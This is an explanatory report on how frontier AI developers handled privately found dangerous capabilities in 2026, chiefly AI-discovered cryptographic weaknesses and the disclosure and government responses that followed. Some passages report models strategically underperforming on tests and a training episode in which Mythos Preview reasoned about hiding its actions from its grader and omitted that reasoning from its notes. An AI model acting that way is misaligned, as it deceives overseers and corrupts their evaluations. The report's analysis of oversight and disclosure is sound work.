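# Who should study, and who should be told about, dangerous AI capabilities found in private

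## What is a privately discovered AI capability, and what can be done with one?

Frontier developers are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A frontier developer is usually the first to learn what its new model can do, often months before anyone else. Much of this knowledge matters only to its business, but some matters to the public. In December 2026, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A capability finding like this is either the knowledge that a model can do something of public importance or the result the model produced in demonstrating it. The finding is private while only the developer and those it chooses to tell have it.

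### How a developer comes to know

Developers begin to learn about a model during training by saving copies of it and testing them. For example, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the document describing the model's abilities and risks), Anthropic reports that early signs in training pointed to very strong general abilities. The company was worried enough to hold a 24-hour safety review, its first of the kind, before letting staff use the model widely. It released an early version internally on February 24, 2026. Testing showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, six weeks after internal use began, and even then gave access only to a small group of partners.

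During those six weeks Mythos Preview was an unreleased model, meaning one that its maker tests or uses but does not offer to the public. It was also in internal deployment, meaning use inside the company that made it. Researchers define that term differently. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) confines it to systems that only the developer can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes models that are also on sale, provided the developer gives them privileged work such as AI research. The wider definition suits capability findings better, since a model that goes on sale in May can produce a finding in March. Staff may also see abilities that customers never will, because companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with requests that a public version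 would refuse.

Companies commonly use models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them, according to *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025). *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers about what companies would do with models able to carry out AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, and the answers are predictions rather than evidence of what companies have done.

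What a developer knows about a model's abilities also depends on how hard it looks for them. Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out what a model can do, through better instructions, software tools, extra training or more computing time. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) shows how much this can matter. Researchers asked Mythos Preview to improve on the best known attack against a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method. At first the model would not work on the problem, responding that there was nothing to find. A researcher replied that models tend to give up on such problems because they think them impossible, and sent a handful of further prompts. Within days the model had an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. A tester who stopped after the first run would have concluded that the model lacked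 this ability.

The episode is probably not an isolated case. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, a research group that tests AI models, which found that, on certain tasks, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a developer's test result as a lower bound on what the model can do, and adds that models can strategically underperform during tests. So a report that a model can do something is much stronger evidence than a report that it can't.

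The most consequential tests that companies run are dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm. They usually cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, and most of these policies set thresholds at which a test result calls for stronger safeguards. A model that crosses a threshold can still be released. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). It still planned a broad release, with the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities limited at first to trusted testers.

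### Abilities, results and behavior

One kind of finding is that a model has a certain ability. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had two Anthropic models try to turn known flaws in Firefox into working attacks. The older model, Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview for this. The skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, which suggests that other developers who pursue the same improvements will end up with models that have it too.

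A finding can also be a particular result that the model produced. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that allowed an attacker to crash machines remotely. Someone could pass on a result like that in a few paragraphs, but most of the danger ends once the developers fix the flaw. There is no similar fix for an ability, because Anthropic can restrict its own model but not one that another company develops later.

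The finding may instead be about how the model behaves. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a training episode in which the model reasoned about hiding its actions from the system grading it and left that reasoning out of its written notes. Nearly all the severe incidents Anthropic reported involved earlier, internal versions, so outsiders who tested only the final model would probably have missed them.

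Many findings are dual-use. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) note in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* that some people apply this term to goods with both civilian and military uses, and others to any technology that can both help and harm. The second meaning is the relevant one for AI. The skill that lets a model repair a flaw also lets it exploit one, so nobody can simply sort findings into those that are safe to publish and those that should be kept secret.

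### Three separate decisions

Private findings involve three separate decisions that debate tends to treat as one: who does the research, who hears the results, and when they hear them. Anthropic's work on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages, shows the difference. The company did the research itself, with about 60 hours of work by an AI model and at a cost of roughly $100,000. It told HAWK's designers in June 2026, gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners, and told the public on July 28. A government laboratory could have done the same research and followed the same timetable, or Anthropic could have told only the designers.

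A legal duty to report findings, which some laws now impose in part, would address corporate secrecy without requiring governments to take over the research. Moving the research into a government agency would not reduce secrecy if the agency classified what it found. A reporting duty could also leave the public uninformed if it only required companies to tell an official.

### Who can hear of a finding, and how much

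Whoever discloses a finding also chooses how much to disclose, and it helps to distinguish three levels.

- *Existence*: the holder tells others only that there is a finding. In April 2026 Anthropic described some unrepaired flaws without naming the software and published a hash of the details, a short string computed from a document. The hash does not reveal the document, but it lets anyone check later that the company had it all along.
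- *Effect*: the holder also tells what the finding affects and how badly. Anthropic has said that Mythos Preview can break a 13-round version of LEA, a cipher for small devices, in under an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher has 24 rounds. The company put off publishing the full results.
- *Method*: the holder also tells how it was done. For HAWK, Anthropic published a full paper with demonstration code.

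The company's main choices look like this.

| Choice | What it makes possible | Level of detail required | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the finding | The company keeps its lead, and attackers learn nothing from it | None | Nobody outside can prepare, or check the company's judgment |
| Tell an official body | Officials can assess the threat and warn others | Effect, often method | Officials may keep the finding for their own use |
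| Tell those who can fix the problem | Repairs can start before attackers know | Usually method | Some problems have no single owner who can fix them |
| Tell an outside evaluator | Independent testers can check the claim and look further | Method, or access to the model | The evaluator depends on the company for access |
| Tell rivals | Other developers can test their own models | Existence or effect | Rivals may copy the ability |
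| Publish | Everyone can check, repair and prepare | Any of the three | Attackers read it too |

A company can combine these choices, and their order matters. Coordinated disclosure means first telling those who can fix a weakness, then telling the public after an agreed delay. O'Brien and colleagues proposed extending this practice from software flaws to dangerous AI abilities. Whoever found one would report it to a central coordinator, which would pass serious reports to the agencies and companies able to respond before the public was told. Charnock and colleagues would instead give summaries to the public and sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties.

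There is a case for telling even rivals about a dangerous capability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) argues that a company or country may gain by warning others that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse, because the others can then help to contain it. In a modest precedent, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models in the summer of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). But those models were already public, so neither company had to reveal a private one.

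### What people fear

The worry about companies is that they have reasons to keep a discovery secret that have nothing to do with safety, and that nobody would notice if they did. The plainest reason, which Delaney and Acharya give, is that a model that speeds up research is worth more to its maker if competitors can't have it. Once a model is on sale, users, academics and journalists probe it. Kwon and Casper observe that a model in internal use doesn't get this outside scrutiny, so regulators know only what the company decides to tell them. Secrecy doesn't make the capability safe either, because anyone who steals the model gets the capability too. The researchers interviewed about internal models did mention some pressures against secrecy, namely the need to earn money from the models, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting.

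Governments raise a different concern because they both defend their countries' networks and employ intelligence services that read other people's communications. An unrepaired weakness can be more useful to those services than a repaired one, so an official body that receives a finding may have a motive to delay the repair, and secrecy rules can hide the delay. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), an article in a small newsletter called The Rupture Brief, warns that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two AI companies and the officials they consult. That warning is about who holds the knowledge and isn't evidence that anyone has misused it.

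Attackers can use published findings before the flaws are repaired. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, software maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found, so releasing the whole list would have given attackers thousands of leads. Other searchers can learn from even a bare announcement that there is something to find. The AES episode suggests that this hint is valuable, since the first obstacle there was that the model treated the search as hopeless. Vague announcements can also cause alarm. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that a week of conflicting warnings about encryption unsettled markets. But if the method is withheld, outsiders cannot catch mistakes. Even with every detail available, two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to satisfy themselves that the AES attack was correct.

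### Encryption in plain words

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. In a symmetric cipher such as AES, both parties hold the same key. A browser connecting to a website for the first time shares no key with it, so the two use public-key cryptography to set one up. The website publishes one key and keeps a related one secret. Computing the public key from the secret one is easy, but the reverse is very hard. Digital signatures use similar mathematics to prove who sent a message.

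*What Is Post-Quantum Cryptography?*, by the US standards agency NIST, explains one such problem. It is easy to multiply two prime numbers, such as 53 and 61, to get 3,233, but finding the two primes from 3,233 takes some trial and error. If the primes are large enough, a conventional computer would need billions of years to find them, according to the estimate NIST cites. RSA, a widely used public-key method, relies on this problem being hard, and its main alternative, elliptic-curve cryptography, relies on a different problem.

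Confidence in these problems comes from decades of failed attempts to solve them quickly, not from a proof that no quick solution exists. If someone finds one in private, every system that relies on the problem becomes weak at once, with no outward sign. Such a flaw is more serious than a programming mistake, which a maintainer can correct in one product, because fixing the mathematics requires longer keys or a different method. In HAWK's case, the work needed to attack the smallest version fell from an expected 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Doubling the key size would restore the intended security but remove much of HAWK's appeal.

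Post-quantum cryptography is a set of encryption and signature methods that run on ordinary computers but should withstand attacks by quantum computers. Quantum computers exploit quantum physics, and a large enough one could factor big numbers quickly, but nobody has built one that large yet. The new methods rely on problems other than factoring, mainly ones about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. NIST finalized its principal standards in 2024, after researchers around the world had spent years trying to break the candidates.

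Adopting a new encryption standard everywhere can take 10 to 20 years, and some of the harm can happen in the meantime. In NIST's *Quantum Computers May Put Internet Traffic at Risk*, agency cryptographer Andrew Regenscheid describes "harvest now, decrypt later", in which an adversary copies encrypted messages today and stores them until it can read them. The tactic works whether the breakthrough is a quantum computer or a mathematical discovery by an AI model. Switching to stronger encryption can't protect the copies an adversary already holds.

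## What happened when AI models found weaknesses in encryption in 2026?

In June 2026, before most of these findings became known, President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, which gave federal agencies until 2035 to move to post-quantum cryptography. According to *Feds*, an article by Matishak and Martin (2026) on the security news site The Record, the most important systems had earlier deadlines of 2030 for the methods that set up keys and 2031 for digital signatures. By December the government was telling the operators of its most sensitive networks to speed up at once, partly because of what AI companies had found.

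The public learned more about some findings than others. In July, Anthropic published full papers on its attacks on HAWK and on weakened AES. It showed its results on lattices to outside cryptographers in November and published them two weeks later. Anthropic and OpenAI also found weaknesses in encryption that the internet relies on today, but the public knows little more than that these weaknesses exist.

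### July: the attacks on HAWK and weakened AES

HAWK was a candidate in a NIST competition for additional post-quantum signature methods and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Its security depends on the difficulty of finding the transformation that turns one description of a lattice into another description of the same lattice. Mathematicians had proved that a certain hidden symmetry would help an attacker find this transformation, but they had not settled whether anyone could find such a symmetry in HAWK's lattice. On July 28 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found one and used it to halve the scheme's effective key length. The researcher guiding the model was not an expert in lattice cryptography. No software had to change because nobody had deployed HAWK.

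The AES attack was even further from practical use. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and the attack works on a version with seven. The attacker must also get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, which is impossible in practice. The method builds on an older technique, in which the attacker computes a huge table in advance and looks values up in it. In the best earlier version, one stage had to try 256 possible values and look up each one. Mythos Preview devised a kind of fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so the attacker no longer has to try each one. The new fingerprint takes longer to compute, but other savings partly offset this, giving the attack its 200- to 800-fold speedup.

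Anthropic called these the strongest attacks it had found. It also asked how researchers should react if a model found a flaw that would let people break systems already in use, and suggested that academia, government and industry would have to work out the answer together. Anthropic faced a version of this question before the end of the year.

OpenAI's models were also getting better at the mathematics relevant to encryption. In October the company released more than 300 results that it said an internal model had produced, which worried some of the world's leading cryptographers, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders*.

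### November: the lattice results

On November 16, Anthropic privately sent a collection of results about lattices to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new body of respected cryptographers. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) describes the group's purpose as giving measured guidance on cryptographic advances. Anthropic also showed the results to the US government before publishing them on November 30. CIRG published its assessment the same day.

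Some lattices have a repeating algebraic pattern, which makes the encryption built on them more efficient. NIST's main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for setting up keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use these structured lattices. Unstructured lattices are less efficient but may give an attacker less structure to exploit. Anthropic's most prominent result was an attack that exploits the pattern in structured lattices and would run on a quantum computer.

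The attack matters because it means that enlarging a scheme's structured blocks adds much less security against a quantum computer than cryptographers had believed. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), for a scheme with a fixed number of structured blocks of size n, the attacker's work grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of log n. As a simplified example, if the power were exactly log₂ n, doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise the work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2⁸¹. If the work grew as 2ⁿ instead, the same doubling would raise it from 2²⁵⁶ steps to 2⁵¹².

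The real attack needs far more operations than this simplified example suggests, because the exponent also contains a factor that grows with the number of blocks. CIRG estimated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. (The observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms.) Older attacks need far fewer operations and are still far from feasible. The standards also gain strength by adding blocks while keeping n at 256, so the speedup that comes with increasing n doesn't directly apply to them.

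CIRG expected someone to improve the attack soon, but left open whether the improvements would reduce the computation needed to break the actual standards. It also mentioned separate attacks on structured lattices that need no quantum computer. These build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems must take to solve, and are only slightly faster than exponential.

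Its main advice was to continue moving to post-quantum methods, since a quantum computer could break the older ones with far less effort. It also recommended combining methods based on different mathematics, choosing the highest security level each application can support, and designing systems so that operators can replace a broken method quickly. On December 3, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results Anthropic reported and remained confident in its standards.

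This is the best-checked part of the affair, because anyone with the expertise can read the papers and redo the cost estimate. But CIRG still had to take Anthropic's word that the company had found no better non-quantum attack on the main lattice systems and no better attack of any kind on the unstructured ones. A failed search is reassuring only if the searchers tried hard, and in the AES episode the model at first refused to try at all. CIRG therefore asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had withstood attack, and how much effort they had spent on each.

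Anthropic had said that the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. Matishak and Martin report that some security experts still objected to the announcement, saying that useful quantum computers are years away and that RSA remains unaffected.

### An order inside OpenAI

On the evening of November 30, news emerged that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had recently told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical or algorithmic problems whose solutions might break cryptography. The Information reported this in *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*, citing an internal message it had reviewed. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'*, adds that Chen wanted any such work kept "need-to-know"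 and feared worse consequences than those of the recent emergency software patches. OpenAI declined to comment.

At that point the order looked to outsiders like the company's own precaution. Three days later the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and eavesdropping agency, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for a pause. If the report is correct, the order was a response to a government request.

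### December 2: two official warnings

The first official confirmation came on December 2, in two documents that differed in tone. The NSA addressed one to the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems, which are the government's classified and military networks. The agency wrote that "frontier SI companies" had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.) It warned that these discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computers, were "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information.

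The other document was a joint statement by the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. After consulting the companies, the three agencies judged that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography." The NSA put its name to both this reassurance and a warning of a significant threat on the same day.

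The two positions are compatible. National security systems hold secrets that may matter for decades, so they have the most to lose from "harvest now, decrypt later", and a threat that is years away for the general public is already a problem for them. The agencies denied only that the threat is both immediate and widespread, so it could still be immediate but narrow, or widespread but later. In their own statement on December 5, the companies wrote that the findings were not an immediate threat "to the public", which also doesn't rule out a danger to a few valuable targets. None of this shows that anyone can mount such an attack, but the agencies' loose wording would still be accurate if someone could.

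The practical advice did little to clarify how urgent the matter was. *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026), from the US think tank R Street Institute, points out that the NSA called for immediate action but listed steps that take months or years, starting with an inventory of where an organization uses encryption. Operators can't issue new certificates until they have set up the authorities that sign them. The institute took "immediate" to mean that organizations should start right away, not finish right away, and feared that rushing would cause outages.

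The agencies also did not identify the discoveries. Anthropic had released its lattice papers two days earlier, and Matishak and Martin could not tell whether the warning was about those. The NSA referred to companies in the plural and did not change its advice to adopt the lattice-based standards, which both hinted that it wasn't.

### December 5: the companies confirm

On December 3 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were the companies behind the warning. The NSA had briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, commented to the newspaper on the record. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, quotes him as saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". The centre told the newspaper that the discovery concerned algorithms other than the lattice ones, and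 Whitehouse saw no immediate threat in it.

Two days later Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed their role in a joint statement. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics rather than in anyone's software, were unrelated to the lattice papers, and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses "promptly" to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They also said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models, and were adding safeguards to stop commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

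The mention of internal models is the companies' only joint, on-the-record indication that they have limited what their own staff can do in this field, and it falls well short of announcing a halt. In the same statement, they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. The White House shared the statement on social media, along with one from Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, praising cooperation between the companies and the government.

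### Did the NSA ask for a pause?

The claim that AI models found weaknesses in encryption rests on unnamed sources. After the New York Times report of December 3, the fullest accounts appeared on Sunday, December 6. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, published in Axios, VandeHei (2026) wrote that AI companies and the administration had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and a federal AI testing center that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help unlock encryption. They had not broken it, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause the work. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies complied.

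Reuters went further the same day, in a report reprinted as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two unnamed people told the agency that all three companies had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Google's work had come almost to a standstill in November, and one of the two dated Anthropic's halt to October. They also described rules that the NSA was considering:

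- US security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work
- limits on customers' ability to use commercial models to find weaknesses in encryption
- a first look for the NSA at any significant code-breaking result

The NSA had shown these proposals to the companies. Reuters could not determine whether they would become formal requirements, or who would enforce them. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) notes that nobody had reported the Google pause before, and that The Next Web had not verified Reuters' account. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that industry and independent experts immediately opposed the proposals.

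The nearest thing to confirmation from a named person came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. On a podcast broadcast that Sunday, he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide that it should settle how such work proceeds and "who sees what when". He in effect acknowledged that the government is in charge, but did not say that it had ordered a pause.

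The NSA responded on December 8 with a statement to Axios that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). It described its work with the companies as a defense against foreign intelligence services that were targeting their models, research and staff. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) presents this as pushback against the reports of a pause request. But the words that Lotz quotes don't mention the request, and an agency that had asked three companies to stop one narrow line of research could still believe that it wasn't slowing technology.

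A request of some kind seems likely. Three news organizations have reported one, the order inside OpenAI is consistent with it, and no company has publicly denied it. The reports may share sources, so they are weaker evidence than three independent reports would be. It is much less clear how completely the companies stopped. Anthropic sent out and published its lattice results in November, during its reported halt, so either it had already finished the work or the halt didn't cover it.

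Outsiders also can't work out exactly how long the government kept the discoveries quiet. If the July attacks were Anthropic's strongest at the time, it probably found the unpublished weaknesses after July 28. If Anthropic stopped work in October because of them, the government knew by then. The delay before the December 2 warning would then be about one to four months. This estimate relies on a single unnamed source for the October date and on a guess about why work stopped.

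### What an outsider can check

Reviery's *What OpenAI and Anthropic's cryptography statement says, and doesn't* (2026), a post on a personal website, goes through the companies' statement sentence by sentence and finds very little that a reader can verify. Readers can verify much more of the published work.

| Claim | Who makes it | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| The attack on HAWK works | Anthropic | Run the published demonstration code |
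| The lattice attack costs far more than older ones | CIRG | Redo the estimate from the public papers |
| Anthropic found no better non-quantum attack on the main lattice systems | Anthropic, as relayed by CIRG | Search independently; Anthropic's own effort is a matter of trust |
| Encryption now in use has newly found weaknesses | Anthropic and OpenAI, US agencies, the UK centre | Compare the statements, but not examine the weaknesses |
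| These weaknesses spare the post-quantum standards | Anthropic and OpenAI | Take it on trust |
| They pose no immediate threat | The companies, US agencies, the UK centre | Take it on trust |
| The companies reported them promptly | Anthropic and OpenAI | Take it on trust, since the dates are secret |
| The companies will move their own systems by mid-2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Test their public websites, but not their internal systems |
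| The NSA asked for a pause | Unnamed people | Weigh the press reports |

The official confirmations carry some weight, because the agencies employ people able to judge such a discovery and Whitehouse vouched for it by name. But they are not independent of one another, because the NSA learned of the discoveries from the companies and then briefed the British. No public source shows that an outside cryptographer has examined the discoveries. As Reviery points out, NIST's expression of confidence on December 3 referred to results that Anthropic had reported, most naturally the lattice papers, and it is unclear whether NIST has seen the secret findings.

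The companies wrote only that they had made their discoveries "separately", so each may have found a different weakness. If both found the same one within a few months, that would be strong evidence that other developers will soon find it too.

Public advice and reassurances also narrow down which algorithm is affected, although no official or company has named it. The recommended move to post-quantum standards suggests that the problem is in public-key cryptography, because those standards replace public-key methods, not symmetric ciphers such as AES. The Financial Times reported that the flaws did not affect RSA, according to a Reuters story that Reviery cites. The NSA's guidance, as Matishak and Martin describe it, also allows larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. That leaves elliptic-curve cryptography as the obvious candidate. This is only a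 guess, but an attacker can make it too.

### Rumors, markets and a faster migration

The rumors started before the official statements. On November 26 the journal Nature ran a story speculating about a potentially devastating cryptographic breakthrough. A cryptic social media post then pointed readers to CIRG's new website, which listed eminent cryptographers but had only a promise of a future statement. Knodel observes that CIRG was set up to calm such situations, but people took its existence as a sign that something terrible had happened. Over the following days, journalists asked in headlines whether AI could break encryption.

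Knodel says everyone should have waited for the disclosure. That was sound advice for the lattice results, since CIRG found no practical threat. But people who worried that AI had found a weakness in the encryption they relied on were partly right. On December 2 the agencies announced such a discovery. It was not the one behind the rumors, but outsiders had no way to know there were two.

The December 2 announcement also triggered a dramatic fall in the price of bitcoin, according to a Reuters report carried by Geo News. Bitcoin relies on digital signatures to prove ownership. The NSA's accompanying guidance told operators of government systems to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that cryptocurrencies use. The NSA did not claim that anyone had broken or weakened those methods, and none of them was approved for use in national security systems at the time. Investors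 had to judge the risk without being told what was threatened or how badly. Rumors about lattices were also circulating that week, so it is hard to say how much of the fall came from the announcement alone.

Partial disclosure also worked as intended. Anthropic and OpenAI moved the migration of their own systems up from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. Cloudflare, which provides security services to many websites, moved its target from 2029 to 2027. Google and the software community Mozilla also sped up. None of them needed the method to be public, because the replacement already existed and the steps were the same whichever older algorithm was weak. If the weakness had been in a system with no replacement, such a vague warning would have given defenders little to do.

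But federal agencies need certified products to move to post-quantum encryption faster. R Street Institute reports that only 16 post-quantum implementations had the required certification in September, with no sign that approvals were speeding up.

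## Should anyone search for dangerous capabilities before they appear in use?

Someone has to decide to look for a dangerous capability before anyone can decide whom to tell about it. A company that suspects its model could break widely used encryption can have the model try, or it can leave the problem alone. In November, OpenAI ordered researchers to leave it alone.

Searching for dangerous capabilities can mean testing what a model can do or looking for real weaknesses in systems people rely on, and some arguments for searching justify only the testing. Anthropic was testing Mythos Preview when it attacked HAWK and weakened AES. The attacks showed that the model was good at breaking codes, and they endangered nobody because no one was using either target. In contrast, the weaknesses the companies disclosed in December are in encryption that protects the internet now.

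### The case for looking

A company that doesn't test a model releases it without knowing what customers can do with it. Anthropic never trained Mythos Preview to attack web browsers and discovered that ability only through testing. Without those tests, criminals with paid accounts might have discovered it first. This is a strong argument for testing, but it doesn't show that a company should go on to attack encryption in use. If a model can break HAWK, its maker already has reason to restrict it.

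The argument for searching real systems is that it gives defenders more time. Replacing encryption everywhere is so slow that even an extra year's warning is valuable. The December disclosures, which depended on a search, led several companies to bring their own migrations forward by years.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) sets out the scientific case for searching. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the 2012 Turing Award for work on the foundations of the field, argues that people should trust a cryptographic system because it has survived determined attacks, not because nobody has published an attack. AI is a new way to mount such attacks and to design stronger systems. When a discovery threatens systems in use, she supports careful disclosure, including closer coordination with national security agencies. But she opposes slowing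 discovery itself, because mathematical discoveries will not stay inside one country or a few companies. She also co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, as the article states.

Her argument is most persuasive for methods that are still candidates. The flaw in HAWK was found before anyone adopted it, so its designers lost a promising scheme but the public was not harmed. When a method is already in use, finding a flaw leaves everyone exposed until they replace it, so the value of the search depends on how quickly they can do that.

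In a related argument for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, Castro (2026) says in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that American consumers, businesses and the government will be more exposed to attack if researchers can't look for weaknesses. His main historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the Clinton administration proposed in 1993. Government agencies would have held spare keys to every chip. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious vulnerability in it, and the administration eventually dropped the plan. The episode is good evidence that outsiders catch mistakes that officials miss, but weaker evidence about the NSA's proposals, because Blaze was examining a new product that few people used and didn't need a secret model to do it.

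The other objections are about rivals. Geller reports that industry and independent experts think research controls would hurt national security. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters, in the report carried by Geo News, that foreign companies would do the work that Americans could not: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' unnamed sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Comparing the two figures exaggerates the effect of the pause, because the 90 days refer to the models' general ability and Anthropic lost two months of work on one subject. Nobody has reported that it stopped improving its models during the pause.

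Limits on research would also exclude some of the people best able to do it. A clearance rule would force American AI companies that employ foreign experts to seek exemptions or reserve key work for American staff. Reuters' other source said some foreign cryptographers could have their own work classified and lose the right to read it.

### The case against looking

If VandeHei is right that the companies have not yet cracked encryption, the most dangerous knowledge doesn't exist yet, and a company that funds the search creates it. The weakness is already in the mathematics, but an attacker can't use it until someone finds it.

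Once the finding exists, someone can steal it, and intelligence officials worried that China might. VandeHei notes that the AI companies secure and police themselves. A mathematical attack is also much easier to steal than a model, since a description of it may fit in a short document. Government custody would not remove the risk. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's own hacking tools, and one of them made the WannaCry computer worm of 2017 possible.

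Searching for a dangerous capability also helps build it. To find out whether a model can break a cipher, researchers write better instructions, build tools and learn which approaches work. They can reuse this work on the next cipher, and so can anyone who steals it. A company that keeps records of successful attacks could train its next model on them, on purpose or by accident.

Finally, a warning is useful only if someone can act on it. If a search found a flaw in a system that had no substitute, the finder would have to keep a dangerous secret for years while others invented a replacement.

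These objections are weaker if someone else would soon make the same discovery. A company that declines to search protects nobody if a hostile government is about to find the same weakness, but the search creates most of the danger if nobody else would find it for decades.

### How often do two searchers find the same flaw?

Researchers have measured this for software flaws, though not for mathematical ones. The two best-known studies both appeared in 2017, and they disagree.

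*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the US research organization RAND, draws on rare access to the records of a private group that finds flaws and writes exploits, programs that take advantage of them. The records covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, all based on zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws for which nobody had publicly released a fix. To measure how often outsiders found the same flaws, Ablon and Bogart modeled an owner who checks the stock at regular intervals and discards any flaw that has become public. In the median year, outsiders had found and disclosed 5.76% of the stock. For 90-day intervals the median was 0.87%, and over the full 14 years the total was about 40%.

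In the same study, Ablon and Bogart estimated that an exploit survives for 6.9 years on average before someone discloses its flaw. Their model assumes the risk of disclosure is constant over time, which implies a rate of about 13% a year, more than double the headline rate of 5.76%. The two figures use different selections of exploits. For example, the survival estimate leaves out flaws that vanished when programmers rewrote the code. The headline rate is also a median, which a few bad years hardly affect. The 5.76% is therefore best read as the low end of what RAND's data support.

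Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used software makers' records instead. They collected 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, and counted those that at least two parties had reported independently. They could usually observe repeat reports only until the maker released a fix, because nobody has much reason to report a flaw after that.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Flaws with a second report | Rediscovery rate |
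|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (web browser) | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox (web browser) | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android (phone operating system) | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

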